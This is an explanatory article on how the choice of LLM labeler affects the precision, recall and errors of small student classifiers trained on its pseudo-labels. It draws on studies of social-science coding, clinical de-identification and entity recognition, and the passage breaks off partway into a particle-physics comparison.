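# How the choice of LLM labeler shapes the precision, recall and errors of a distilled student model

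## What is a student trained on an LLM's labels, and how are its errors measured?

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A program usually learns to do this from examples, and for a long time people labeled thousands of them by hand. A large language model (LLM), a general system such as GPT, Claude or Qwen that follows written instructions, can now do this labeling. Developers have the LLM label a sample of texts, train a much smaller model on that sample, and run the small model on the remaining texts.

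The LLM is the labeler, though many papers call it the teacher or the annotator, and the small model trained on its labels is the student. These labels are pseudo-labels, meaning that a model assigned them and training treats them as correct. Some of them are wrong, and a labeler may also tend to flag too much or too little. A student may reproduce these faults or avoid some of them, and telling which requires a few exact measures.

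### From unlabeled texts to a working student

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, applied a four-step procedure to 14 classification tasks from published social science. They began with a labeling prompt, which describes the category and is given to the LLM with each text. They ran GPT-4 with this prompt on 250 texts that people had already labeled, and adjusted the wording to bring GPT-4's labels closer to the human ones. GPT-4 then labeled 1,000 more texts for each task.

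In the third step they fine-tuned three students, BERT and two related models, on those 1,000 pseudo-labels. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned general patterns of language, using examples of one task. BERT is an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers. A final layer then uses these numbers to compute a score for each class. BERT has about 110 million parameters, compared with an estimated 1.7 trillion for GPT-4. In the last step they scored each student on 1,000 human-labeled texts that were not used in training.

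Gold labels are the human or expert labels treated as the truth in such a test. Pangakis and Wolken point out that human coders can make correlated mistakes, so some of a model's apparent errors may be the coders' errors. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, add that gold texts must stay out of the prompt and the training data, since leakage inflates the score.

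Cost is the most common reason for using a student. Pangakis and Wolken cite a study of 6.2 million tweets, each with four labels, that would have cost nearly $9,000 to label with GPT-4 alone. Prices have fallen since, but collections have grown. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to find elementary-school material in FineWeb-Edu, a very large set of educational web pages, and estimated that labeling all of it with an LLM would cost about $46 million at Gemini Flash prices. They had an LLM label a subset and trained two students on those labels. The first was a very light word-based classifier. The second, a modern version of BERT that costs 50 times as much to run, was used only on documents that had passed the earlier filtering.

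Speed is a related reason to train a student. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a student with half a billion parameters that works 50 times faster than its labeler, Qwen2.5-32B. Developers depend heavily on such speedups when they select training text for new language models. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) call the combination of LLM labels and a small classifier the dominant approach to this filtering since 2024. For example, the developers of the Japanese language model LLM-jp-4 had Qwen3-32B judge the educational value of web pages, trained a BERT-based student on those judgments, and ran the student on all 24.5 billion documents of the FineWeb collection (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

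Privacy matters more to hospitals, companies and researchers who hold personal data. Fang and colleagues warn that sending such texts to a cloud provider can conflict with data protection law. A small student runs on the data owner's machines, so the texts it labels stay there, but if the LLM labeler is in the cloud, the training sample still has to be sent to it. Using an LLM that the owner can download and run locally avoids this.

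### Hard and soft labels

A hard label is a single class, such as "complaint", while a soft label gives a probability for each class, such as 0.7 for "complaint" and 0.3 for "other". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the name distillation to training a small model on a large one's outputs in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked mainly with soft labels and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. An image classifier will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and a student trained on these ratios learns which classes resemble each other. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the soft labels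 of a larger network, which made 67.

An LLM normally answers a labeling prompt with one word or number, so the students discussed here mostly learn from hard labels. The term "distillation" now covers training on both hard and soft labels.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are complaints, and a classifier has to flag the complaints. Each message ends in one of four outcomes, and a table that counts them is a confusion matrix. With made-up but realistic figures it might look like this:

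| | Complaint | Not a complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 true positives | 765 false positives | 1,565 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives | 8,235 true negatives | 8,435 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive, here 1,000 of 10,000, or 0.10. Recall is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags, 800 of 1,000, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, 800 of 1,565, or 0.51. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items that the classifier flags, 765 of 9,000, or 0.085.

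Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is 0.90 in this example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score the same. In an example from a Google machine learning course, where only 1% of items are positive, a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

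F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.62 for the complaints. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. But a classifier with precision 0.80 and recall 0.51 would also have an F1 of 0.62. It would miss about half the complaints and raise few false alarms, while the classifier in the table finds most complaints but also flags many other messages. F1 alone is therefore too coarse for studying what a student learns from its labeler.

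Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes. In the example, F1 is 0.62 for complaints and 0.94 for everything else, so macro-F1 is 0.78. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found a second formula in use under the same name. It averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example it gives 0.80, which is only slightly different, but Opitz reports that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Macro-F1 values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

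The same counts apply to span extraction, where a model marks stretches of text such as names or addresses. Precision is the share of marked spans that are correct, and recall is the share of true spans that the model found. True negatives have no natural count, since a text contains very many stretches that nobody would mark, so evaluations usually omit accuracy and the false positive rate, which both depend on that count.

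All these values depend on a threshold. A student such as BERT produces a score between 0 and 1, and its user decides how high the score must be for an item to be flagged. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 catches both, while a threshold of 0.95 catches only the first. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but also loses some true positives. A classifier's operating point is its precision and recall at the chosen threshold. A labeler that returns only hard labels gives the user no score to apply a threshold to, so its operating point depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

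Scores at one operating point can also hide large differences in how models rank items. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes two students, with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same LLM labels for several hundred thousand documents. They had similar classification scores but ranked documents quite differently, especially those the larger student scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to the language model's training corpus produced the most consistent benchmark gains, which showed that the smaller student had been discarding useful text.

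### How prevalence changes precision

Precision depends on how common the positive class is, even when the classifier itself stays the same. Let p be the prevalence, t the recall and f the false positive rate. Among N texts there are p·N positives, of which the classifier flags p·t·N. There are (1 − p)·N negatives, of which it flags (1 − p)·f·N by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes N and leaves

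precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 0.10, t = 0.80 and f = 0.085, the classifier flags 800 complaints and 765 other messages out of the 10,000, so its precision is 800 / 1,565 = 0.51. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 0.90 if half of all messages were complaints and 0.09 if only 1% were. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the same effect in screening tests. The rarer the disease, the less likely a positive result is to be correct, while the test's sensitivity (its recall) stays more or less stable.

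When positives are rare, small changes in the false positive rate have a large effect on precision. In the example, halving the rate from 0.085 to 0.0425 raises precision from 0.51 to 0.68, while raising recall from 0.80 to 0.90 instead raises precision only to 0.54. A labeler that marks slightly too many negatives as positive can therefore have high recall and accuracy and still produce a training set in which about half the examples labeled positive are wrong.

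The formula also matters for interpreting test results. Fang and colleagues advise balancing a gold set across categories so that a few common ones do not dominate the evaluation. Balancing helps measure recall on a rare class, but precision on a balanced set will be far higher than on a collection where positives are rare. To estimate precision on that collection, one has to put t and f from the test into the formula along with the collection's real prevalence.

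### Accuracy and fidelity

A student can be compared with its labeler as well as with gold labels. Fidelity is the share of items on which the student and labeler give the same output, whether or not that output is right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, insisted on separating fidelity from the student's performance on new data, because discussions of distillation often treat a better student as proof that it copies its labeler more closely.

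The following table shows four invented students on a yes-or-no task with 100 texts. When the LLM and a student are both wrong about a text, they must have given the same answer, so fidelity is the sum of "both right" and "both wrong".

| Case | Both right | Only labeler right | Only student right | Both wrong | Fidelity | Labeler accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good labeler, close copy | 90 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 95% | 93% | 92% |
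| Poor labeler, close copy | 58 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 96% | 60% | 60% |
| Poor labeler, student corrects it | 55 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Good labeler, student learns badly | 55 | 38 | 5 | 2 | 57% | 93% | 60% |

The second student has the highest fidelity of the four but is wrong on 40 texts, while the third disagrees with its labeler on 40 texts and is much more accurate as a result. Stanton and colleagues observe that a student that matched its labeler perfectly could never outperform it. In their experiments on image recognition, where student and teacher were identical networks, extra training images raised fidelity and lowered accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so more accurate, fidelity and accuracy rose together. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between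 agreement and performance in language models, though it measured agreement by the similarity of written responses, which is quite different from classification.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so high fidelity is not in itself evidence of copying. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models, none trained on another's output, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of items, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Their remedy is to train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and check whether it agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does. If it does, the agreement comes from general competence.

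Some published scores measure agreement with another LLM, rather than accuracy against human gold or fidelity to the labeler. Idahl and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 documents labeled by Gemini-3-Pro, and the "gold annotators" in *Essential-Web v1.0* are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a reasonable way to compare systems at low cost, but a student gets credit for repeating the labeler's mistake when the reference model makes the same one.

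### Random and systematic label errors

A random label error is one that nobody could predict from the input. LLMs often choose their words partly by chance, so a labeler may mark a vague message as a complaint on one run and as something else on the next. A systematic label error is one that the labeler repeats on a recognizable kind of input. For example, Fang and colleagues had an LLM score the specificity of people's study goals from 0 to 2, and compared ten of its scores with those of experts. Seven of the LLM's scores were one point too high, and none were too low. In one of the seven cases, the LLM's written reasoning described the goal favorably as measurable and actionable as well as specific, though Fang and colleagues regard the first two qualities as distinct from specificity. They concluded that the prompt had probably not defined specificity fully enough. Revisions to the prompt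 eventually raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, from 0.22 to 0.89.

The confusion matrix does not separate the two kinds of error. The 765 false positives among the customer messages could be random errors, spread evenly over the messages that were not complaints. They could also all be polite questions about refunds, which the labeler flags whenever they contain the word "refund". Precision is 0.51 in both cases, but the difference matters a lot for training, because a student can learn a false rule about refunds from the text of the messages, while random errors give it no such rule to learn.

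## Does a student's balance of precision and recall follow its labeler's?

GPT-4 tended to flag too much in the tasks that Pangakis and Wolken collected, and their design shows whether its students did the same. For each of the 14 tasks, people and GPT-4 labeled the same 1,000 training texts. One BERT student learned from GPT-4's labels and another from the human labels, with the same training settings, so the labels were the only planned difference between them. These are the medians over the 14 tasks, scored on the human-labeled test texts:

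| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The student trained on GPT-4's labels was close to GPT-4, with high recall and a precision of about one half. The student trained on 1,000 human labels had nearly the same F1, but its precision was higher than its recall. Pangakis and Wolken concluded that LLM labels suit tasks where finding the positives matters more than avoiding false alarms.

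The labels date from 2023, several model generations ago. When Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 repeat the labeling six months later, its average F1 rose by only 0.022, so the result does not depend on one version of that model. Other labelers could still produce a different result.

### The balance in each task

The median precision and median recall come from different tasks, so together they may not describe the student's performance on any single task. For the student trained on GPT-4's labels, the median precision of 0.50 lies between its precision on pro-immigration speeches and on mentions of religion, while the median recall of 0.74 lies between its recall on anti-immigration speeches and on mentions of race.

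The results for each task allow a better test. Recall divided by precision gives the number of texts flagged per real positive, because the true positives in the two measures cancel. A ratio of 1 means that the classifier flags as many texts as there are real positives, though not necessarily the right ones, and a ratio of 2 means that it flags twice as many. The table gives this ratio for 12 of the tasks, calculated from the rounded scores that Pangakis and Wolken published.

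| Category to be flagged | GPT-4 | BERT, GPT-4 labels | BERT, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political groups | 2.63 | 3.90 | 0.76 |
| Race or ethnicity | 2.24 | 1.43 | 0.65 |
| Religious groups | 1.87 | 1.71 | 0.95 |
| Anti-immigration speech | 1.54 | 1.53 | 0.75 |
| Criticism of a research paper | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.71 |
| Sentence about the past | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Any speech on immigration | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
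| Gender or sexuality | 1.21 | 1.37 | 0.86 |
| Sentence about the future | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Sentence about the present | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Neutral immigration speech | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Pro-immigration speech | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.10 |

The effect can be large, as it was for mentions of political groups. The published accuracies imply that a little under 60 of the 1,000 test texts mentioned such groups. GPT-4 flagged about 150 texts, the student trained on its labels about 220, and the student trained on human labels about 45.

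In 12 of the 14 tasks, the BERT student trained on GPT-4's labels leaned the same way as GPT-4 between precision and recall, while the student trained on human labels did so in 3. In the last rows of the table, GPT-4 flagged slightly too few sentences about the present and too few pro-immigration speeches, and in both cases its student had lower recall than the student trained on human labels. GPT-4's labels moved the student in the direction of GPT-4's own errors, which did not always mean higher recall.

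Counting the tasks in which student and labeler lean the same way overstates the evidence, though. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, also favored the same one of precision and recall as GPT-4 in 12 tasks when it learned from GPT-4's labels, but it did so in 9 tasks when it learned from human labels. The two versions of DistilBERT differed more in how far they leaned. With human labels, its ratio stayed between 0.78 and 1.16, except in one very rare category where it found no positives. With GPT-4's labels, it flagged 3.6 times as many texts as it should have for political groups and 2.5 times as many for religious groups.

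Pangakis and Wolken warn that a classifier built on GPT-4's labels would magnify any bias in them. The table only partly supports this. The student's excess of positive labels was larger than GPT-4's for political groups, gender and criticism, but smaller for race and religion. The table omits two tasks on fear speech and hate speech. In one of them, GPT-4 flagged 1.6 times as many posts as it should have, while its BERT student flagged only 0.79 times as many as it should have.

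While adjusting their prompts, Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4's most common mistakes were false positives on texts with language loosely associated with the topic. At first, it marked any speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration. Clearer prompts lowered recall in more tasks than they raised it, as one would expect if GPT-4 had been labeling too many texts as positive.

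Pangakis and Wolken also tested whether unstable labels were hurting the student's performance. They had GPT-4 label each text three times and removed the texts on which its answers differed, about 250 of 1,250 per task. GPT-4 was much less accurate on these texts, yet removing them lowered the student's F1 by an average of only 0.004. This suggests that the student is limited mostly by labels that GPT-4 gives consistently, though we can't tell from F1 whether the balance of precision and recall changed.

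### A lower threshold or a worse ranking

A student may flag too many texts for one of two reasons. It may rank the texts well, with the real positives near the top, but use too low a threshold, which is easy to raise. Or it may rank them badly, so that no threshold separates the positives well, and fixing that requires better labels or a better student.

A precision-recall curve helps distinguish a change in threshold from a worse ranking. It plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Moving the threshold only changes the position on the curve, while a worse ranking lowers the curve. Pangakis and Wolken drew such curves for students trained on each kind of label and found that GPT-4's labels reduced the area under the curve only slightly. This suggests that the students differ mainly in how readily they assign the positive label.

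However, the curves pool all 14 tasks, so common categories influence them most. The most common category was positive in 61% of texts and several others in only a few percent, so a poor ranking in a rare category would barely change the curves.

Results on the separate tasks are more mixed. In 8 of them, the BERT student trained on GPT-4's labels had higher recall and lower precision than the one trained on human labels, which is what a lower threshold would produce. In 2 it had higher precision and lower recall. In 3 it had lower precision, lower recall or both, with no gain in either, so a different threshold is an unlikely explanation. The last task had so few positives that the student trained on human labels found none.

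When one student has higher recall and lower precision than another, it may also be worse at ranking the texts. On criticism of research papers, the student trained on GPT-4's labels had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.56, while the student trained on human labels had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.54. If the students differed only in their thresholds, their precision would be nearly equal at such similar recall. The student trained on GPT-4's labels was also worse on both measures than GPT-4 itself, which had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.63. On mentions of race, however, GPT-4's labels gave a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.77, against 0.71 and 0.46 with human labels. There, the student trained on GPT-4's labels had the higher F1 and may well have ranked the texts at least as well as the other student.

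Both faults occur, and the threshold probably accounts for more of the difference in most tasks. Measuring how much would require a separate curve for each task.

### Labeler and student on medical records

*SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) used a newer labeler for a different kind of task, de-identifying clinical notes, which means finding and replacing names, dates and other details that could reveal who a patient is. Low recall exposes patients' identities, and low precision removes useful text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled about 13,000 notes from Stanford's hospitals, and two student models learned from those labels. The stronger student was DeBERTa v3, an encoder with 184 million parameters. The test set held 1,381 other notes in which trained annotators had marked 10,229 identifiers.

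| Type of identifier | Labeler precision | Labeler recall | Student precision | Student recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Doctor | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| ID number | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Phone | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Age | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Hospital | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Location | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
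| Web address | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The student's balance of precision and recall closely follows its labeler's. Gemini marked about 1.3 hospitals for every real one, and so did the student. Gemini marked too few locations, at 0.77 per real one, and the student marked slightly fewer, at 0.71. The student's recall was also generally lower than Gemini's, and the difference was statistically significant for every type except web addresses, of which the test set had only 82.

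The student seems to have lost recall because it often marked too little of an identifier, not because it missed the identifier entirely. This is a narrower explanation than the one given by Posada and colleagues, who describe the loss as an expected result of compressing a large model into a small one. The table counts an identifier as found only if the student's marking covers at least 80% of its characters. Posada and colleagues also scored each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Averaged over the nine types, token recall was 0.94 for Gemini and 0.93 for the student, while token precision was 0.93 and 0.89. The student therefore lost more precision than recall on tokens, although the reverse was true for whole identifiers.

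The resemblance between labeler and student is weaker evidence of inheritance here than in the comparison on social-science texts, because no student learned from human labels on the same notes. The two may make similar errors because some categories are difficult. Posada and colleagues tested three other LLMs, and all of them also had low precision on hospitals and low recall on locations. Two older models, trained on human-labeled radiology reports and never on Gemini's labels, had even more false positives for hospitals. The better of them had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.90. These models show that a model can over-mark hospitals without learning to do so from Gemini, although they are an imperfect control because the radiology labels defined "hospital" differently. The gold labels are also not fully independent of LLMs, because an LLM made a first pass over the notes before the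 annotators reviewed them.

The second student, BioClinical ModernBERT, is a further reason for caution, since the same labels can evidently produce quite different balances of precision and recall in two students. It marked about 1.5 ages for every real one, while Gemini, which supplied the labels, marked 1.06. It also marked 1.6 web addresses for every real one, although Gemini had marked too few. Some of this excess probably comes from splitting single items into several markings, since its precision on web addresses was 0.83 when measured by token but 0.43 when measured by whole address.

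### The prevalence gap in talk about homelessness

When someone uses a classifier to measure how common an opinion is, the classifier's balance of precision and recall determines the estimate. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) studies this with posts, news and council meetings about homelessness in ten American cities. Annotators trained with local charities sorted 1,698 texts into 16 overlapping categories, such as "provide a fact or claim" and "not in my backyard", which means opposition to shelters or housing nearby. The paper measures each LLM's prevalence gap, which is the share of texts the model flags minus the share that is truly positive.

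The gap can be written with the same ratio as before. If p is the prevalence, a classifier flags a share p × recall / precision of all texts, so

prevalence gap = p × (recall / precision − 1)

The gap is zero whenever precision and recall are equal, whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.3. It measures their balance, not how many texts are labeled correctly.

All six LLMs in the study flagged too many texts as "not in my backyard", by 11.5 percentage points on average. Only about 2.5% of the texts belonged in that category, so even GPT-4.1's gap of 4.0 points meant that it flagged about 2.6 texts for every real one. The mistakes resembled GPT-4's on immigration. Words about housing or homelessness appeared in 90% of the texts that at least three models wrongly flagged and in 72% of the texts that were correctly left alone. Question marks appeared in 33% and 10%, respectively. Karr and colleagues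 infer that the models treat talk about housing as opposition to it.

Whether GPT-4.1 flagged too many texts or too few depended on the category. It flagged too many in 13 of the 15 categories that were common enough to measure. It flagged 37 points too many for "provide an observation", but 8 points too few for "provide a fact or claim". A student trained on several categories would therefore have to inherit the labeler's tendency in each one separately.

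Karr and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 48,389 further texts and trained students on the result. ModernBERT, a recent encoder, reached a macro-F1 of 35.23 out of 100, compared with 25.46 when trained on human labels alone. This does not show that GPT-4.1's labels were better than human ones, because the human-labeled training set was about forty times smaller and the two versions were scored on different parts of the gold set. BERT also improved, from 16.56 to 20.04, but RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, fell slightly from 18.82 to 18.27.

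These students did not reproduce GPT-4.1's excess of "not in my backyard" labels. The prevalence gap on that category was about zero for ModernBERT and RoBERTa, and −1.1 points for BERT. Karr and colleagues used half of the gold texts to choose the threshold that gave the best F1 for each category, and measured the gap on the other half. This tuning probably cancelled the labeler's excess on this category, and it needed only a few hundred human labels.

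That fits the idea that much of the inherited imbalance lies in the threshold, but the result covers only students that had already been adjusted, so it doesn't show how much they over-flagged before. The size of the gap is also weak evidence of accuracy, since RoBERTa had a gap of zero but a poor macro-F1. Karr and colleagues report the students' gap only for this category. They expect GPT-4.1's errors to persist in others, so they advise cities to keep checking any such monitor against human labels.

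### Students more cautious than their labeler

An experiment at Microsoft, published in 2024, had the opposite result. GPT-4 labeled tens of thousands of conversations from Bing's chat assistant by both user intent (10 categories) and topic (25 categories). For each conversation, it named the best category and every other category that applied. The students were much simpler than BERT. An existing model turned each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier learned to predict GPT-4's labels from those numbers. The researchers tried logistic regression, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network.

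People labeled 400 English conversations for the test. On the single best category, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority slightly more than people agreed with each other. For topics, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 between GPT-4 and the majority and 0.62 between pairs of people. When the complete set of categories had to match, kappa was only 0.10 between GPT-4 and the majority, compared with 0.47 between people. GPT-4 added far more categories than people did, which gave it high recall and low precision.

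When the students predicted all the categories that applied, they assigned them less freely than GPT-4, with higher precision and somewhat lower recall. When they predicted only the single best category, the better students were about as accurate as GPT-4. On intent, for example, logistic regression reached 0.658 and GPT-4 reached 0.655.

Limited capacity may help explain why the students had higher precision than GPT-4, but it is probably not the main cause. A simple classifier working from a fixed embedding may be unable to reproduce GPT-4's reasons for adding a third or fourth category. If that were the main cause, a more flexible student should have come closer to GPT-4's low precision, but the neural network, which was more flexible than logistic regression, had the highest precision of all.

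Rare categories are a better candidate explanation. With 25 topics, most conversations are negative for any given topic, and a student that sees few positive examples often learns to flag very little. The single-label scores are consistent with this. On intent, the decision trees scored only about 0.01 below GPT-4 in accuracy but 0.10 below it in macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The same tendency appears even with human labels in the social-science tasks, where BERT found no mentions of race when trained on 250 labels and fewer than half when trained on 1,000.

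The threshold could produce the same result without any weakness in the student. If GPT-4 adds a secondary category to 40% of the conversations of a certain kind, a student that has learned this frequency correctly gives each of them a score of about 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.5 it flags none. The student would then drop the labels that GPT-4 adds only sometimes and keep those it adds nearly always. The Microsoft researchers did not vary the threshold to test this, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the threshold and how much from the rarity of the categories.

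The Microsoft result also conflicts less with the earlier ones than it appears to, because it compares students only with their labeler. Pangakis and Wolken found the same shift on mentions of race, where GPT-4 had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.92, and its student had 0.54 and 0.77. That student flagged fewer texts than GPT-4 did, but it still flagged 1.4 for every text that actually mentioned race, while the student trained on human labels flagged 0.65. A student's own tendency to under-flag rare categories can offset part of its labeler's over-flagging. Measuring the part that remains requires a second student trained on human labels, which the Microsoft experiment did not include.

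## Does the student make the same individual mistakes as its labeler?

In the social-science tasks, GPT-4 and the student trained on its labels had nearly the same median precision and recall. But two models can have the same scores and make mistakes on different texts. If a labeler and its student each miss 200 of 1,000 complaints, both have a recall of 0.80, whether they miss the same 200 or a completely different 200.

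Weakness on the same categories also doesn't show that the student and its labeler make the same individual mistakes. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) examined errors by hand and found that both the LLM labeler and its student did worse on rare classes. But the social-science students trained on human labels also did badly on rare classes.

If a student repeats its labeler's mistakes, using the labeler to check the student's output will not catch them.

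### Subtracting the overlap that would occur anyway

If the labeler and the student each missed 20% of 1,000 complaints for unrelated reasons, they would both miss about 40 of the same complaints (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2). A larger overlap would not prove that the student inherited its mistakes from the labeler, because some complaints are vague or sarcastic and almost every model misses them. The control is the same small model trained on human labels, as in the comparison of precision and recall.

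Suppose the student misses 130 of the labeler's 200 missed complaints, and the control misses 80 of them. Then 80 of the shared misses would probably have happened anyway, and the labeler's labels account for the other 50. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, define this difference in general form:

excess agreement on errors = (share of the labeler's errors that the student repeats) − (share that the control repeats)

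In the example, the difference is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. They also calculate this difference for the items the labeler got right, which shows how much of the labeler's correct behavior the student adopted.

But a control trained on human labels usually makes fewer errors of every kind, so it will also repeat fewer of the labeler's. Some of the 25 points could come from poor labels making the student worse in general, without it copying particular mistakes. Stanton and colleagues recommend using the student of an independent teacher, which is a stricter control if both teachers are equally accurate. The threshold also matters, because a student that flags more texts will repeat more of the labeler's false positives whatever it has learned.

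Stanton and colleagues used the stricter control in 2021 and found little copying. They trained students on the soft labels of a group of five image classifiers. In their best setting, student and teacher agreed on 86% of new images, but students of an independent teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well.

Copying was incomplete even on the training images. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a small network into another with the same architecture, the two agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Training converged on a different solution, although an exact copy was possible in principle. A student matched its teacher on more than 99% of new images only on a much easier task, recognizing handwritten digits.

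### Named entities labeled by an LLM

The closest evidence on LLM labels comes from named entity recognition, a form of span extraction in which a model marks names and gives each a type, such as "person" or "chemical". In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had two open LLMs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, mark the entities in four datasets. They trained students on these labels and scored them on human-labeled test texts. They also used LLM labels to choose the training settings, to imitate a project with no human labels.

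They mainly aimed to test training methods that ignore suspect labels, but the F1 scores below (out of 100) come from ordinary training of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT.

| Dataset | LLM labeler | Student, LLM labels | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 entity types) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
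| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The student trained on LLM labels scored within about 3 points of its labeler on every dataset. Training the same model on human labels instead raised its score by 9 to 17 points, so it could have done much better with correct labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that label quality sets a practical ceiling on the student, although the student scored slightly higher than its labeler on NoiseBench.

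They then checked whether the LLM had also been wrong at each place where the student made an error in the test texts.

| Student's error | Share of these errors where the LLM also erred | Measure it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 81.1% | Both |
| Missed entity | 78.9% | Recall |
| Invented entity | 63.4% | Precision |
| Wrong type | 55.1% | Both |

The student never trained on these test texts, so it cannot have memorized the LLM's answers to them. Either it learned a pattern of mistakes that carries over to new texts, or the same places are difficult for both models.

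Taken at face value, the shares mean that the student's recall depends more on its labeler than its precision does. Only about a fifth of the entities it missed were ones the LLM had handled correctly, while more than a third of the entities it invented were in places where the LLM had made no mistake. Merdjanovska and colleagues similarly conclude that students largely inherit missed entities and wrong boundaries, but that the link to the labeler's errors is weaker for invented entities and wrong types.

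This ranking is uncertain because the overlap expected by chance differs between the types of error. If an LLM misses 30% of all entities, about 30% of an unrelated student's misses will fall on the same ones. But two unrelated models would almost never invent the same entity, because a text contains so many stretches that are not entities. The 63% overlap for invented entities may therefore exceed chance by more than the 79% overlap for missed ones. However, some phrases look so much like names that many models would mark them, so even unrelated models may invent some of the same entities.

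The paper doesn't include a control for the overlap that would separate these possibilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues had already trained the model needed for one, the XLM-RoBERTa student with human labels, but they report its F1 and not how often it makes errors in the same places as the LLM.

The student's F1 gives a rough estimate of how many of its errors the LLM labels caused. 1 − F1 equals the number of false positives and false negatives divided by the combined number of marked and true entities. On NoiseBench it is 15.6% with LLM labels and 5.2% with human labels, so the student trained on human labels makes about a third as many errors. Even if the student trained on LLM labels repeated all of those errors, the difficulty of the task for this model would not explain the other two thirds of its errors. The same calculation gives about half for OntoNotes and BC5CDR, and about a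 third for Wikigold. A large part of the student's errors therefore comes from the LLM's labels, though F1 can't show whether these are the same individual errors that the LLM makes.

### A control from particle physics

A particle physics study, which involves neither text nor LLMs, has the control that the entity study lacks. Proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and a jet tagger is a classifier that picks out the jets that came from a top quark. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled each of six large taggers into each of five small ones with about 200,000 parameters, giving 30 teacher-student pairs. As a control, they also trained each student without a teacher, on the true labels alone.

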